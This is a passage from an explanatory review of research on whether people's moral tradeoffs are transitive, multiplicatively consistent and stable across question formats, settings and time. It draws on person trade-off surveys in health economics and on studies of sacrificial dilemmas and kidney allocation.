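The reason is mathematical, so it applies to people too. Suppose someone always chooses A over B, B over C and C over A in one set of questions, and always makes the opposite choices in another. Their choices form a cycle in each set, but if a researcher averages the two sets, every choice has a probability of 50%, which fits both the weak utility model and the general random utility model. Averaging can make answers pass the random utility test, but it can't make passing answers fail, because an average of mixes of rankings is itself a mix of rankings. With the weak utility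 model, averaging can also make passing answers fail, as when the academic's three daily rankings combine into a cycle.

Wasson and colleagues cite the 28-person study as an example of research that pools answers. Pooling answers about different examples of the same principle matters because the examples vary so much. In Wasson and colleagues' vignettes, violations of physical care ranged from a boy setting traps to kill stray cats to a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. Violations of fairness ranged from a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike to a tenant bribing a landlord to repaint their apartment first. Someone could have firm views about every pair of examples and still seem unsure whether harm is worse than unfairness. So the low-noise model might have done poorly partly because the principles are so broad, and the general random utility model might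 have done well partly because of pooling.

Pooling different people's answers can also hide fixed ratios. Suppose half of the participants in the war study counted a civilian as worth two soldiers and the other half as worth five. If each civilian sacrificed saved three soldiers, the first half would sacrifice all the civilians they could and the second half would spare them all. The average would look like an even compromise, though nobody had chosen one. If people's ratios varied widely enough, the average would shift gradually as more soldiers could be saved, just as it would if each additional life counted for less. The fitted function therefore can't show that individuals lack constant ratios, and the evidence for that comes from the compromises individuals made.

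Some methods produce a ranking whether or not individual judgements are transitive. Blumenau and Lauderdale asked survey respondents in Britain and the United States to compare pairs of moral violations and analysed the answers with a model that assumes a single underlying scale. Such a model can show which violations people tend to consider worse, but its ranking is not evidence that anyone's judgements are transitive.

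A study could avoid pooling by using one example of each principle and asking the same person about every pair twice a session, as Birnbaum did with gambles. With seven examples and 30 sessions, each person would have to give 1,260 answers. But moral vignettes are often memorable, and someone who has judged the boy with the traps before may repeat their answer instead of making a new judgement. Using different examples reduces this problem, but then the researcher has to pool answers across examples or collect enough answers about each pair of examples.

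## Do stated moral ratios multiply?

People whose rankings are transitive can still state ratios that don't multiply. Health economists and psychologists have tested for this inconsistency since the 1990s, mostly with a survey method called the person trade-off, in which respondents judge how many people helped in one way are worth a given number helped in another.

### How a person trade-off works

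A researcher describes two groups of patients, such as people who are blind and people blind in one eye. The respondent then says how many cures of one-eyed blindness would do as much good as 10 cures of blindness. An answer of 200 gives a value ratio of 20:1. Other surveys start with 100 patients in each group and shrink the group the respondent prefers until they no longer prefer it.

If n cures of condition A are as good as m cures of condition B, and every cure of the same condition counts equally, then one cure of A is worth m/n cures of B. To test for multiplicative consistency, researchers ask people to compare A with B, B with C, and A with C. Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004) give an example in *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*. If treating 1 person in state A is as good as treating 10 in state B, and treating 1 in state B is as good as treating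 10 in state C, then treating 1 in state A should be as good as treating 100 in state C.

A person who says 30 instead of 100 has given a less extreme direct answer than the two steps imply. Some surveys instead ask how few people in the worse state would be enough, so the ratios are fractions. With two steps of 0.1, the prediction is 0.01, and a less extreme direct answer is higher, such as 0.03.

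### Direct comparisons are usually less extreme

Ubel and colleagues (1996), in *Individual utilities are inconsistent with rationing choices*, surveyed economics students twice. They first measured how bad each student thought three health conditions were. In the second survey, they asked the students to choose which patients to treat, with the numbers set so that each student should have been indifferent, given their earlier answers. Instead, the students' choices placed between 10 and 100,000 times more value on treating severely ill people than those answers had implied. The choices also conflicted with one another. A treatment that seemed ten times as beneficial as another in one scenario seemed a hundred times as beneficial in others. About three quarters of the respondents gave direct comparisons that were less extreme than their other answers implied.

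That last figure comes from *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle* (Dolan and Tsuchiya, 2003), which reports a similar test with 130 residents of York. Each resident considered five groups of people, aged 5, 20, 35, 55 and 70, who would all die within days. They ranked the groups by who should get five more years of life, then compared their first, third and fifth choices in pairs.

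In one version, the average resident thought that saving 59 people of their third-choice age was worth saving 100 of their fifth-choice age, and that saving 52 of their first-choice age was worth saving 100 of their third. Saving 31 of the first-choice age should therefore be worth saving 100 of the fifth (0.59 × 0.52 = 0.31), but the average answer was 43. The prediction is 0.33 if we multiply each person's answers before averaging. Dolan and Tsuchiya also varied the order of the questions and the size of the less preferred group:

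| Size of less preferred group | When the direct question came | Average prediction | Average direct answer | People whose direct answer was above their prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | First | 0.33 | 0.43 | 83% |
| 100 | Second | 0.34 | 0.31 | 52% |
| 1,000 | First | 0.25 | 0.37 | 85% |
| 1,000 | Second | 0.24 | 0.36 | 81% |

The averages roughly agree in the second row, but very few individuals in any version gave answers that multiplied.

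When Dolan and Tsuchiya excluded people whose direct comparison was no more extreme than one of the two steps, the average answers moved close to the predictions. This removed between 10% and 41% of each group. They suggest that future studies should check for such people. But the exclusion rule itself produces part of the improvement. If the steps are 0.6 and 0.5, the prediction is 0.3, and the rule excludes only people who answer 0.5 or more. In general, it excludes only people whose direct answers are above their predictions or equal to them. In three of the four versions, about three quarters of those who remained still gave direct answers above their predictions.

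Schwarzinger and colleagues gave 44 master's students all ten comparisons among four chronic health states and a fatal one. They analysed the 39 who were willing to trade and ranked the states consistently, and none met even a minimum standard of multiplicative consistency. The students did no better when the states were close in severity, or when preventing death was not one of the options. The researchers also raised the reference group from 10 to 100 people for 22 of the students, which didn't help either.

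The results look better in a much larger survey. Peasgood, De Silva Perera and colleagues (2026), in *Are Health Gains to Children and Adolescents More Important Than Health Gains to Adults?*, asked 2,098 Australians to choose between treating younger and older patients. Someone who compared 4-year-olds with 40-year-olds, for example, also compared each group with 14-year-olds. When people could say that they had no preference, 55% gave direct answers within 20 people of the number predicted by their other two answers. When they had to choose, 43.4% did.

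This test is easier to pass. Someone who always gives the groups equal priority passes automatically, because 1 × 1 = 1. About 27% gave equal priority when comparing two-year life extensions for younger patients and adults. People with mild preferences can also pass easily. If each step is 90 people for 100, the prediction is 81 for 100, so direct answers of 90 and even 100 fall within the margin.

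### Comparing research instead of patients

The same problem appears outside ethics. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), Sempere asked six researchers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, to compare 15 documents. These ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Using an app, the researchers stated how many times as valuable one document was as another. The app's sorting method ruled out cycles in the ranking, but the ratios could still conflict.

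One researcher, Misha Yagudin, valued document M at 2 times L, L at 100 times K, and K at 2 times J. Multiplying these ratios makes M worth 400 times J, but when comparing M with J directly, Yagudin gave a ratio of 33. Another researcher, Gavin Leech, gave answers that implied a ratio of 50,000 along one chain of comparisons and 10 along another, although he was trying to be consistent and mostly succeeded.

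Sempere thinks the estimates were noisy, and notes that the researchers spent only an hour or two on the task and might have been more consistent with more time. Noise could plausibly explain a few conflicting answers like these. It is a less plausible explanation for the health surveys, because random errors should make the direct answer too extreme about as often as not extreme enough. In three of the four York versions, more than 80% of people erred in the same direction.

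### When compressed answers still multiply

A common explanation is that people compress their answers, so large ratios come out too small. In *Measuring value tradeoffs*, Baron (2000) treats ratios that don't multiply as one case of a general insensitivity to quantity. In another case, a 1995 survey about car safety devices, people said they would pay only about 20% more to cut their risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000.

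Compression alone does not stop ratios from multiplying, however. Let r be the true ratio of A to B and s the true ratio of B to C, so that the true ratio of A to C is rs. If a person states each ratio raised to the power k, the two steps still multiply to give the direct answer:

r^k × s^k = (rs)^k

The safety devices could fit this pattern. If people pay 20% more each time the risk reduction triples, they will pay 44% more when it grows ninefold, because 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

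The ratios stop multiplying if the person also multiplies every answer by a constant, c. The product of the two steps is then c²(rs)^k, while the direct answer is c(rs)^k, so the product is c times the direct answer. The table shows this for k = 1/2 and c = 2:

| | A to B | B to C | Product of the two steps | Direct answer for A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ratio | 4 | 25 | 100 | 100 |
| Square root | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
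| Twice the square root | 4 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

People might behave as if they were applying such a constant because they pull their answers towards a number that seems typical. In the last row, that number is 4. A true ratio of 4 stays the same, larger ratios fall towards it, and smaller ones rise, so a true ratio of 1 becomes 2. If m is the typical answer, a true ratio r is stated as m(r/m)^k, so c is m^(1−k). When m is 1, c is also 1 and the ratios multiply, so pulling answers towards equality can't explain the survey results. Pulling them towards another number can.

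*Types of inconsistency in health-state utility judgments* (Baron and Ubel, 2002) describes the extreme case, in which someone answers "half" to every question. Their answers for the two steps multiply to a quarter, but their direct answer is a half. In the paper's first experiment, 114 people answered questions about paralysis, blindness, deafness and death. On average, the direct ratio was about 1.5 times the product of the two steps. Baron and Ubel suggest that people tend to give answers near the middle of the scale.

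Fixed true ratios could produce answers like these. In the last row of the table, halving each stated ratio and then squaring it recovers 4, 25 and 100. But a researcher who sees only the answers 4, 10 and 20 can work out c (4 × 10 / 20 = 2) and not k. If k were 1, the true ratios would instead be 2, 5 and 10. So even if we assume that the true ratios are fixed, we can't work out what they are from these answers.

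Ratios that multiply may still be wrong for the same reason, so Baron and Ubel also checked whether the parts of an interval add up to the whole. If going from normal health to blindness is 30% of the way to death, going from blindness to death must be the other 70%. Someone who states the square roots of these fractions will give about 55% and 84%, which add up to 139%, even though their ratios multiply. In the first experiment, people on average put the step from normal health to a disability such as paralysed legs at 47% of the way to death, and the step from the disability to death at 61%. The total was 108%, so their answers failed both tests.

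### Round numbers and anchors

Rounding could also make ratios inconsistent, because a person whose exact answer is 43 may say 40 or 50. But rounding can move an answer in either direction, so it doesn't easily explain why direct comparisons are usually too moderate. Baron and Ubel also worried that people were saying 100 when they meant something slightly lower. In a second experiment with 68 people, they replaced the blank space with buttons that included 99, 95 and 90, but the ratios still failed to multiply.

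Baron, Wu and colleagues (2001), in *Analog scale, magnitude estimation, and person trade-off as measures of health utility*, suggest that people anchor on one condition when they judge another, and then don't adjust enough for the difference. Whether this explains the results depends on how people adjust. If a person starts from equality and moves only halfway to the true ratio, true ratios of 2, 3 and 6 become 1.5, 2 and 3.5. The first two multiply to 3, so the direct answer of 3.5 is more extreme than their product, the opposite of what the surveys found. If the questions ask for fractions instead, true ratios of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 become about 0.75, 0.67 and 0.58. The first two multiply to 0.5, so the direct answer of 0.58 is less extreme than their product, as in the surveys.

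Researchers have found overly moderate direct answers to both kinds of question, so this form of anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Anchoring on a typical answer, as in the compression model, fits both results if the typical answer is above 1 when people give whole numbers and below 1 when they give fractions. It also fits Schwarzinger and colleagues' finding that comparing similar states didn't help, because the constant c distorts small ratios as much as large ones.

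### Fair shares

The person trade-off asks who should get treatment, so answers may reflect fairness as well as the size of each benefit. Baron and colleagues suggest that people may want to give every patient an equal chance regardless of condition, or to treat the worst-off first. Either wish could make them pay too little attention to how much worse one condition is than another.

To test this, Baron and colleagues asked 20 people, mostly students, to make person trade-offs and also to say how many times as bad one condition was as another. The second question has no patients competing for treatment, so fairness shouldn't affect it. On average, people judged blindness in one eye to be 0.138 times as bad as blindness in both, and blindness in both to be 0.174 times as bad as blindness combined with deafness. If these ratios multiply, blindness in one eye should be 0.024 times as bad as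 blindness combined with deafness, about a fortieth. When people compared those two conditions directly, their average answer was 0.106, about a ninth. Answers to the two kinds of question did not differ significantly in how inconsistent they were.

Baron and Ubel's larger experiment supports this result. Participants judged directly how large one difference in health was compared with another, and these judgements were as inconsistent as the person trade-offs. Answers that treated two differences as equal were most common when both involved saving lives, perhaps because people think that everyone has an equal claim to be saved. But when Baron and Ubel removed these answers, the direct ratio rose slightly, from 1.52 to 1.60 times the product of the steps. So fairness isn't needed to explain why the ratios don't multiply, although it may well explain some of the large gap that Ubel and colleagues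 found between the students' treatment choices and their judgements of severity.

### Reluctance to trade

Some people will favour one group, but only up to a point. Peasgood and colleagues give the example of someone who accepts 50 patients in place of 100 in all three comparisons. Multiplying the ratios from the two steps gives 25 patients for the direct comparison, but this person won't go below 50. Peasgood and colleagues therefore don't treat a failed test as a sign of carelessness.

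A person with such a limit could still have a fixed ratio for how much each group benefits. They might believe that one treatment does four times as much good as another but think it unfair to let one patient outweigh more than two others. The ratio they would use to allocate treatment isn't fixed, though, because their limit applies to whichever two groups are competing. A hospital deciding how to spend its money needs the ratio for allocation.

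Baron and Ubel reply that ratios must multiply even when they measure what society should do. Suppose someone says that curing 200 people of blindness in one eye is as good as curing 50 of blindness in both, and that curing those 50 is as good as saving 10 lives. If they also say directly that the 200 cures are as good as saving 18 lives, then saving 12 lives is better than the cures according to their first two answers but worse according to the third. Acting on such ratios could waste lives, as with the hospital departments that traded at different rates. That risk is a good reason not to base policy on the answers, but it doesn't show that the person misreported their view.

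Dolan and Tsuchiya's alternative explanation is that people care about the absolute difference between the sizes of the two groups. Helping 31 people instead of 100 means 69 fewer get treatment, while helping 310 instead of 1,000 means 690 fewer do. They predicted that larger groups would make the direct answers even less extreme compared with the steps, and they did.

However, giving some weight to the number of people treated would not stop the ratios from multiplying. Suppose the benefits to three patients are worth 1, 2 and 4, and a respondent adds 1 for each person treated. The values become 2, 3 and 5, and the ratios still multiply, since 3/2 × 5/3 = 5/2. The explanation works only if the reluctance to leave people untreated grows out of proportion to their number. In that case the ratio depends on the size of the groups, so it isn't fixed.

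Some people may not want to trade at all. In Peasgood and colleagues' survey, 55% said that priority for life-extending care should be the same regardless of age, about twice the share who gave younger patients and adults equal priority when comparing two-year extensions. Some called the questions "discriminatory" or "ageist". Peasgood and colleagues suggest that a person trade-off can lead people to trade even when they had no clear preference beforehand. If so, the survey may have produced ratios that those people didn't have before.

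### What the method assumes

Doctor, Miyamoto and Bleichrodt (2009), in *When are person tradeoffs valid?*, worked out what has to be true for person trade-offs to measure value. Besides some background assumptions about rational choice, the usual version of the method needs three conditions:

- Anonymity means that it doesn't matter which person gets a given improvement in health.
- Marginality means that only each person's own chances of improvement matter, and not how those chances are linked.
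- Additivity means that improvements can be split up or combined without changing their total value, so moving one person from poor to fair health and another from fair to good is worth as much as moving one person from poor to good.

They tested the last two on 113 students. One question about marginality described two equally large groups in poor health. Under one policy, there was a 50% chance that both groups would recover and a 50% chance that neither would. Under the other, exactly one group would recover, with equal chances for each. Every patient had a 50% chance of recovery under either policy, so marginality requires indifference between them. About 40% of students were indifferent, and a similar share were indifferent in a second test, but only about 25% were indifferent in both.

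In the additivity test, students compared two policies for two groups, one in fair health and the other in poor health. The first policy moved each group up one level. The second moved the group in poor health to good health and left the other group in fair health. Both policies would leave one group in good health and one in fair health, but most students preferred the policy that helped both groups.

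The students rejected additivity more clearly, but its failure can't explain why ratios don't multiply. Doctor and colleagues show that a looser version of the method works without additivity. This version gives each change in health its own number (going from death to blindness might count as 0.2 and going from death to full health as 1), and ratios between such numbers always multiply.

If marginality fails, the value of helping one person can depend on what happens to others, and there may be no single number for each change. This is a more serious threat to fixed ratios, but the evidence for it is weaker because the students who weren't indifferent didn't significantly favour either policy. Exact indifference is also a demanding test, and a slight preference for one policy might have little effect on a ratio.

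### Making people revise their answers

Researchers can also ask people to correct their ratios. The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates how much health the world loses to each disease and injury, used person trade-offs to measure how bad various conditions are. It asked participants two questions and told them that this would reveal logical inconsistencies. Participants whose answers didn't fit a particular formula had to change them.

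Mansley and Elbasha (2003) prove in *Preferences and person trade‐offs* that rational people's answers need not fit this formula. It holds only if a person's view of social value has two features, which some participants may have rejected. The revision may therefore have forced some of them to give final answers that didn't match their views.

A reasonable person could easily break a rule that links two such questions. Suppose someone believes that blind people have an equal claim to be saved and that blindness is still worth curing. They might say that saving 100 blind people's lives is as good as saving 100 sighted people's lives, and that curing 250 people of blindness is as good as saving 100 lives. If we treat both answers as measures of how bad blindness is, they conflict, because the first implies that blindness is no loss and the second implies that it is 40% as bad as death.

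Even the looser version of the method requires ratios to multiply, so that requirement is easier to defend than requiring this kind of agreement. Baron and colleagues also used a gentler procedure, in which they interviewed 22 people, pointed out conflicting ratios, and asked the interviewees whether they could make the ratios consistent and still express their true opinions. Nearly everyone was willing to try, and the inconsistency in their person trade-offs fell by more than half on a logarithmic scale but didn't disappear.

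In another experiment, some of the 60 students practised making their ratios consistent on one kind of question. They then answered questions about different conditions, and were more consistent than untrained students even on a kind of question they hadn't practised. Baron and colleagues think this may be because people have an underlying scale of severity, which the questions distort and training helps them to express. But the students could also have learned to calculate the third answer from the first two, which would make their answers multiply even if they had no such scale.

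If training uncovered an underlying scale, different methods should agree more closely afterwards. In the interviews, the average gap between person trade-offs and ratings on a line from no impairment to a severe condition fell from 0.187 to 0.151, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the gap narrowed mainly because people lowered ratings that had been too high, and making the ratios multiply did not seem to contribute.

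## Do moral tradeoffs stay the same when the question, setting or date changes?

Even ratios that multiply may not be fixed. The same person may give different ones when the question, the setting or the date changes.

An answer may change because of noise, which should shift people's answers in both directions, or because of bias, a systematic shift that people wouldn't defend if they noticed it. The two situations may also differ in a way that matters morally, which is the context theory's explanation. A group's average may stay the same even when many members change their answers, because individual changes can cancel out.

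### Choosing, rating and matching

Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking which option is better should produce the same ranking. Lemli and Landy (2025), in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, tested it with pairs of cancer programs. One program in each pair saved a higher percentage of patients, and the other relieved a painful symptom. There were three ways of asking which was more ethical to fund:

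- In a choice task, people picked one of the two programs.
- In a rating task, they scored each program.
- In a matching task, one program's survival rate was missing, and they filled in the figure that would make the two programs equally ethical to fund.

A matching question asks what value would make two options equally good, and a person's answer implies which option they prefer. Suppose one program saves 80% of patients and relieves their chest pain, while the other saves 88% and leaves them in pain. Someone who says the second program would need to save 84% to be as good as the first should choose the second, since it saves 88%.

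*Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies, with 719 participants in total, that used the same approach with sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone kills one person to save others. *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2023) describes the main comparison, between killing one person indirectly to save 5 and killing one person directly, with heinous violence, to save 100. The table shows how often people favoured the option that saved more lives. The effect size is the difference between the tasks in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary.

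| Options | Participants | Choice or rating | Matching | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killings (choice) | 97 | 60% | 92% | 1.26 |
| Killings (rating) | 93 | 53% | 93% | 1.45 |
| Killings, same people about two weeks apart | 134 | 53% | 86% | 0.81 |
| Cancer programs | 149 | 60% | 85% | 0.75 |
| Cancer programs, same people at least 13 days apart | 138 | 44% | 59% | 0.31 |

In most rows the majority stays on the same side, so the ranking reverses for some individuals but not for the group. In the last row the majority switches sides, from 59% to 44%, which is the best evidence that the shift isn't just noise. Random errors pull percentages towards 50%, so a noisier choice task could turn 92% into 60%, but it could not push 59% below 50%.

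Many individual judgements also changed in ways the last row does not show. Averaged over the nine pairs of programs, about 29% of judgements favoured survival in matching and symptom relief in the other task, as Lemli and Landy had predicted. Another 17% changed in the opposite direction. In total, about 45% of judgements changed, while the group's overall preference moved by only 15 percentage points. If noise causes equal numbers of changes in each direction, it accounts for about 34 of the 45 percentage points of change, and the task accounts for the rest.

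### Why matching favours numbers

One possible cause is that people start from the number they are shown when they fill in the other. Someone shown that the indirect killing saves 5 people may say that the direct killing would need to save 20 to match it, so saving 100 is more than enough. Someone shown that the direct killing saves 100 may say that the indirect killing would need to save 60, so saving 5 falls far short. Both answers imply a preference for saving 100.

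This can't be the whole explanation, because a similar shift appears when people have no other number to start from. Landy and colleagues asked some people how many lives a direct killing would need to save to be right. On average, their answers implied that 50 lives were enough in 5.55 of six scenarios. Other people, asked whether killing one person to save 50 was right, approved in only 4.02 of the six. Asking how many lives would be enough suggests that some number must be, which may lead people to name one when they would otherwise reject the killing.

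In *Noticing negligence or noticing numbers?* (Vazquez, Lemli and colleagues, 2026), participants judged how much punishment people deserved for negligent acts. The study varied which feature, the negligence or the harm, had a number. The negligence, for example, was either "drank eight beers" or "was extremely drunk". Choices mostly followed the harm, and ratings depended more on the negligence, but matching answers mostly followed whichever feature had the number. The matching result looks like bias, because stating how many beers a driver drank doesn't make the driver more blameworthy.

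Person trade-offs in the health surveys that ask for a number are matching tasks, so their ratios may give more weight to the number of patients than the same respondents would when choosing between two options. In the killing example, someone who says the direct, violent killing must save 20 lives to match an indirect killing that saves 5 is using a ratio of 4. If they then choose the indirect killing that saves 5 over a direct one that saves 100, their choice implies a ratio of more than 20.

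Landy and colleagues conclude that people at least sometimes construct moral judgements in the moment. If each person had a settled judgement and every task measured it accurately, the tasks would agree. The conclusion is reasonable, but a person could also have a settled ratio that each task distorts differently. In the cancer study, people who did better on a test of analytic thinking showed fewer of the predicted reversals, though the correlation was modest (−0.25). This result is consistent with both explanations.

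### Judging options together or apart

People's sensitivity to numbers also depends on whether they have something to compare them with. In an experiment with 305 people, Landy and colleagues had some participants rate only the indirect killings, some only the direct killings, and some both on the same page. When different people rated them, the indirect killing that saved 5 scored 1.32 and the direct killing that saved 100 scored 0.13. When the same people rated both, the scores were 0.50 and 0.59.

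The order reversed when people saw both options, but the gap shrank from 1.19 in one direction to 0.09 in the other. Individual answers had a standard deviation of nearly 3, so it is safer to say that seeing both options removed the penalty for the more violent method.

The usual explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate alone. Most people can tell that a violent killing is horrible without comparing it with anything, but they may not know how impressed to be by a treatment that saves 85% of patients. Lemli and Landy found this pattern in a third study of 126 people. Participants who saw the cancer programs one at a time rated them about equally, with an effect size of 0.02. Those who saw them side by side favoured the ones that saved more patients, with an effect size of 0.49. (About half of the original 249 participants had failed a comprehension check, but including them gave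 similar results.)

Lemli and Landy also describe experiments by Arvid Erlandsson in which people rated programs that helped different groups. The number helped made little difference to the ratings when people saw one program at a time, but a large difference when they saw the programs together. So the insensitivity to numbers that Yudkowsky blames on the brain's failure to multiply comes partly from having nothing to compare a number with.

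The number of people a program saves matters just as much whether or not another program is on the same page, so giving it more weight in a side-by-side comparison is a bias. This bias could badly distort a ratio. If people rating the programs separately give similar ratings to saving 5 lives and saving 100, a researcher relying on those ratings would infer that the additional 95 lives were worth almost nothing.

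### The order of the questions

Earlier questions can affect later answers even when every question uses the same dilemma. Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, gave 179 people a bridge dilemma based on the case of pushing a man to his death to save others. The number of lives saved both rose and fell across the questions.

Someone who thinks that saving 20 people justifies pushing the man should change their answer at 20, whether the number of people saved is rising or falling. But they might start to approve only when the number rises to 50, and then keep approving until it falls to 10. This dependence on direction is called hysteresis. Most participants were consistent, while 24.6% (44 people) showed either a shift at a threshold or hysteresis. Only hysteresis is an order effect, so at most a quarter showed one.

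Hysteresis can be rational. Someone who finds any ratio between 10 and 50 acceptable may keep their previous answer until the ratio in the question leaves that range. The order of the questions then determines which acceptable answer they give. If they believe in one exact ratio, however, hysteresis is a bias.

Expertise may not protect people from order effects. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) points out that, in experiments, several of the irrelevant influences that affect everyone else also affected professional moral philosophers. It cites work by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, which included tests of order effects.

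### Attention to rules or consequences

The setting can also change what a person thinks about. *Principled moral sentiment and the flexibility of moral judgment and decision making* (Bartels, 2008) reports three studies of this. In one, people's judgements depended on whether a dilemma drew more attention to moral rules or to the consequences of the choice. They also depended on how strongly people agreed with rules against causing harm, and on whether they tended to think intuitively or deliberately.

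In the other two studies, Bartels asked people to evaluate policies that would knowingly damage a resource to prevent greater damage. When people judged such a policy alone, their approval depended on their moral rules. When they also saw the alternative of letting the greater damage happen, the total damage mattered more. Judgements about the killings and the cancer programs followed the same pattern.

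Psychologists later used the term "moral flexibility" for the idea that people sincerely want to follow their moral beliefs, but context strongly influences which beliefs they apply. Someone might judge causing a death to be as bad as losing four lives when thinking about consequences, but as bad as losing eight when thinking about the rule against killing. They may not be looking for an excuse in either case.

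Whether such a shift is a bias depends on what the setting changes. A dilemma that draws attention to a rule may also involve a promise or a betrayal that deserves extra weight. The person could then defend both judgements, as the context theory allows. They can't defend both this way if they judge the same policy differently because they have seen an alternative, unless the alternative changes what is reasonable to expect of someone.

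Extra options can influence choices without making any such difference. Suppose a donor is torn between a program that helps more people and one that helps needier people. A third program helps equally needy people but fewer of them than the second. Nobody should choose it, but adding it may make the second program look better, which psychologists call an attraction effect. *Ethical choice reversals* (2024) examines such effects in ethical decisions and attributes some of the variation to how individuals rank the options' features. A group's average could therefore understate the effect on each person, because an option that looks inferior to one participant may not look inferior to another.

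### Tradeoffs people refuse to consider

Some people object to the question itself. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "taboo tradeoff" for an exchange between something people hold sacred, such as a life, and something ordinary, such as money. A tragic tradeoff is a choice between two sacred things.

Tetlock and his colleagues asked people to judge a hospital administrator who had to choose between paying for an operation to save a child and spending the money on other hospital needs. People thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even if he then saved the child. When he had to choose between two children, they thought better of him if he took longer.

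Refusing to compare a life with money isn't the same as giving life infinite value, as Yudkowsky's example of the extra mile showed. People who refuse may think that openly weighing a child's life against a budget shows the wrong attitude. That is a moral view they would defend, so a researcher who treats the refusal as noise has misunderstood it. Still, we can infer very little from the refusal about what ratio, if any, their other choices imply.

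The form of the question can make people with strong moral beliefs look more or less willing to trade. Someone with strong views about nature may refuse to open a dam if doing so would kill some species of fish downstream but save others, whatever the numbers. Bartels and the psychologist Douglas Medin found that people with strong moral beliefs could appear more sensitive to numbers when a series of questions took the tradeoff for granted, asking whether they would act if it killed 2 species, then 6, then 14. A survey that allows only yes or no may therefore suggest that someone follows an absolute rule, even if a graded series of questions would yield a ratio.

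### The same dilemmas a week later

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people to judge six sacrificial dilemmas twice, 6 to 8 days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing one person's death. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names in the second week to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

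Almost half of the ratings (49%) changed, by an average of nearly two points. In 14% of cases the person switched sides of the scale, and in about another 11% they moved onto or off the midpoint. More than half of participants (54%) switched sides on at least one dilemma, so the changes weren't confined to a few erratic people. Even so, ratings in the two weeks correlated at 0.66, so people were not forming their judgements from scratch each time.

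Noise could produce this much switching. In Birnbaum's error model, someone who always favours the same side but has an error rate of 7.6% would switch on 14% of questions. The model also predicts that, in a third week, people would switch back on half of the questions where they had switched before, and would switch on about 8% of the others.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of the participants a third time. The odds of switching sides on a dilemma were about five times as high for people who had switched on it before. A change that someone makes for a reason should usually last, so this suggests most of the changes had no such reason. Only 16% of participants said that thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their mind on any of them, and those people accounted for less than a fifth of the switches.

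People's judgements about more ordinary moral questions seem no steadier than their judgements about dilemmas involving killing. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared the dilemmas with questionnaire items, such as whether it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. The questionnaire data came from 127 people in another research project, and the results are given as ranges across five kinds of moral concern.

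| Judgements | Time between answers | Answers that changed | Answers that switched sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, first to second round | 6–8 days | 48% | 14% |
| Dilemmas, second to third round | 6–8 days | 43% | 12% |
| Questionnaire, first to second round | 2.5 years | 44–51% | 13–20% |
| Questionnaire, second to third round | 1 year | 34–45% | 10–15% |

Nearly the same proportion of answers changed over a week as over two and a half years, though the comparison is rough because the people and the questions were different. If people's values drifted steadily, many more answers should have changed over the longer period. The similarity therefore suggests that most of the variation is already present within days. The questionnaire answers did change more over 2.5 years than over one year, but practice may explain part of the difference, because the dilemma answers also changed more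 between the first two rounds than between the last two, although the intervals were equal.

Individual answers can change without affecting a group's average. If 7% of answers switch from approval to disapproval and another 7% switch the other way, the overall split stays the same. A survey that reported only the split would not show these changes.

### Unsteady choices or changing weights

A person's choices can vary even if their ratios don't. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They analysed answers from 52 people in the larger of their two studies. Six pairs of patients were repeated. Three were easy pairs that almost everyone agreed about, and three were controversial. In one controversial pair, one patient would gain 25 years of life and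 had two elderly dependents, while the other would gain 20 years but had waited longer and would be able to work more.

People departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time on the easy pairs and 12% to 14% of the time on the controversial ones. They took longer over these inconsistent answers, so haste doesn't seem to be the cause. People were least consistent when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority.

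This is what we would expect from someone with constant weights who makes errors. Boerstler and colleagues use a standard model that gives each patient a score by multiplying each feature, such as years of life gained, by its weight and adding up the results. If S is the score, then:

log(probability of choosing A / probability of choosing B) = S(A) − S(B)

The person chooses A half of the time when the scores are equal, 88% of the time when A's score is 2 points higher, and more than 99% of the time when it is 5 points higher. Their answers therefore vary more when the scores are close, even though the weights are fixed.

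To see whether the weights changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 83% of all possible pairs of patients, compared with 78% for models of two different people. For simulated people who applied one rule perfectly, agreement was 89% rather than 100%, because 60 choices aren't enough to identify the rule exactly. The real participants were therefore only 6 percentage points below this benchmark, and ordinary errors could explain some of that gap.

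A larger study gives better evidence that some people's weights change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed kidney choices from 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated questions 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Among the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less stable, a model fitted to one session usually predicted choices less well the later they were made. Constant noise wouldn't explain this decline, because it would make the predictions poor from the start.

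The 147 people who were more stable on both measures also changed, relying more and more on the feature that already mattered most to them. If that feature was years of life gained, its value relative to time on the waiting list rose over the two weeks. Keswani and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may have grown tired and taken a shortcut, which would make their earlier answers a better guide to their values. Or practice may have helped them settle on a view, in which case the later answers would be the better guide. Choices alone can't show which is right.

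### Beliefs that shift to fit a judgement

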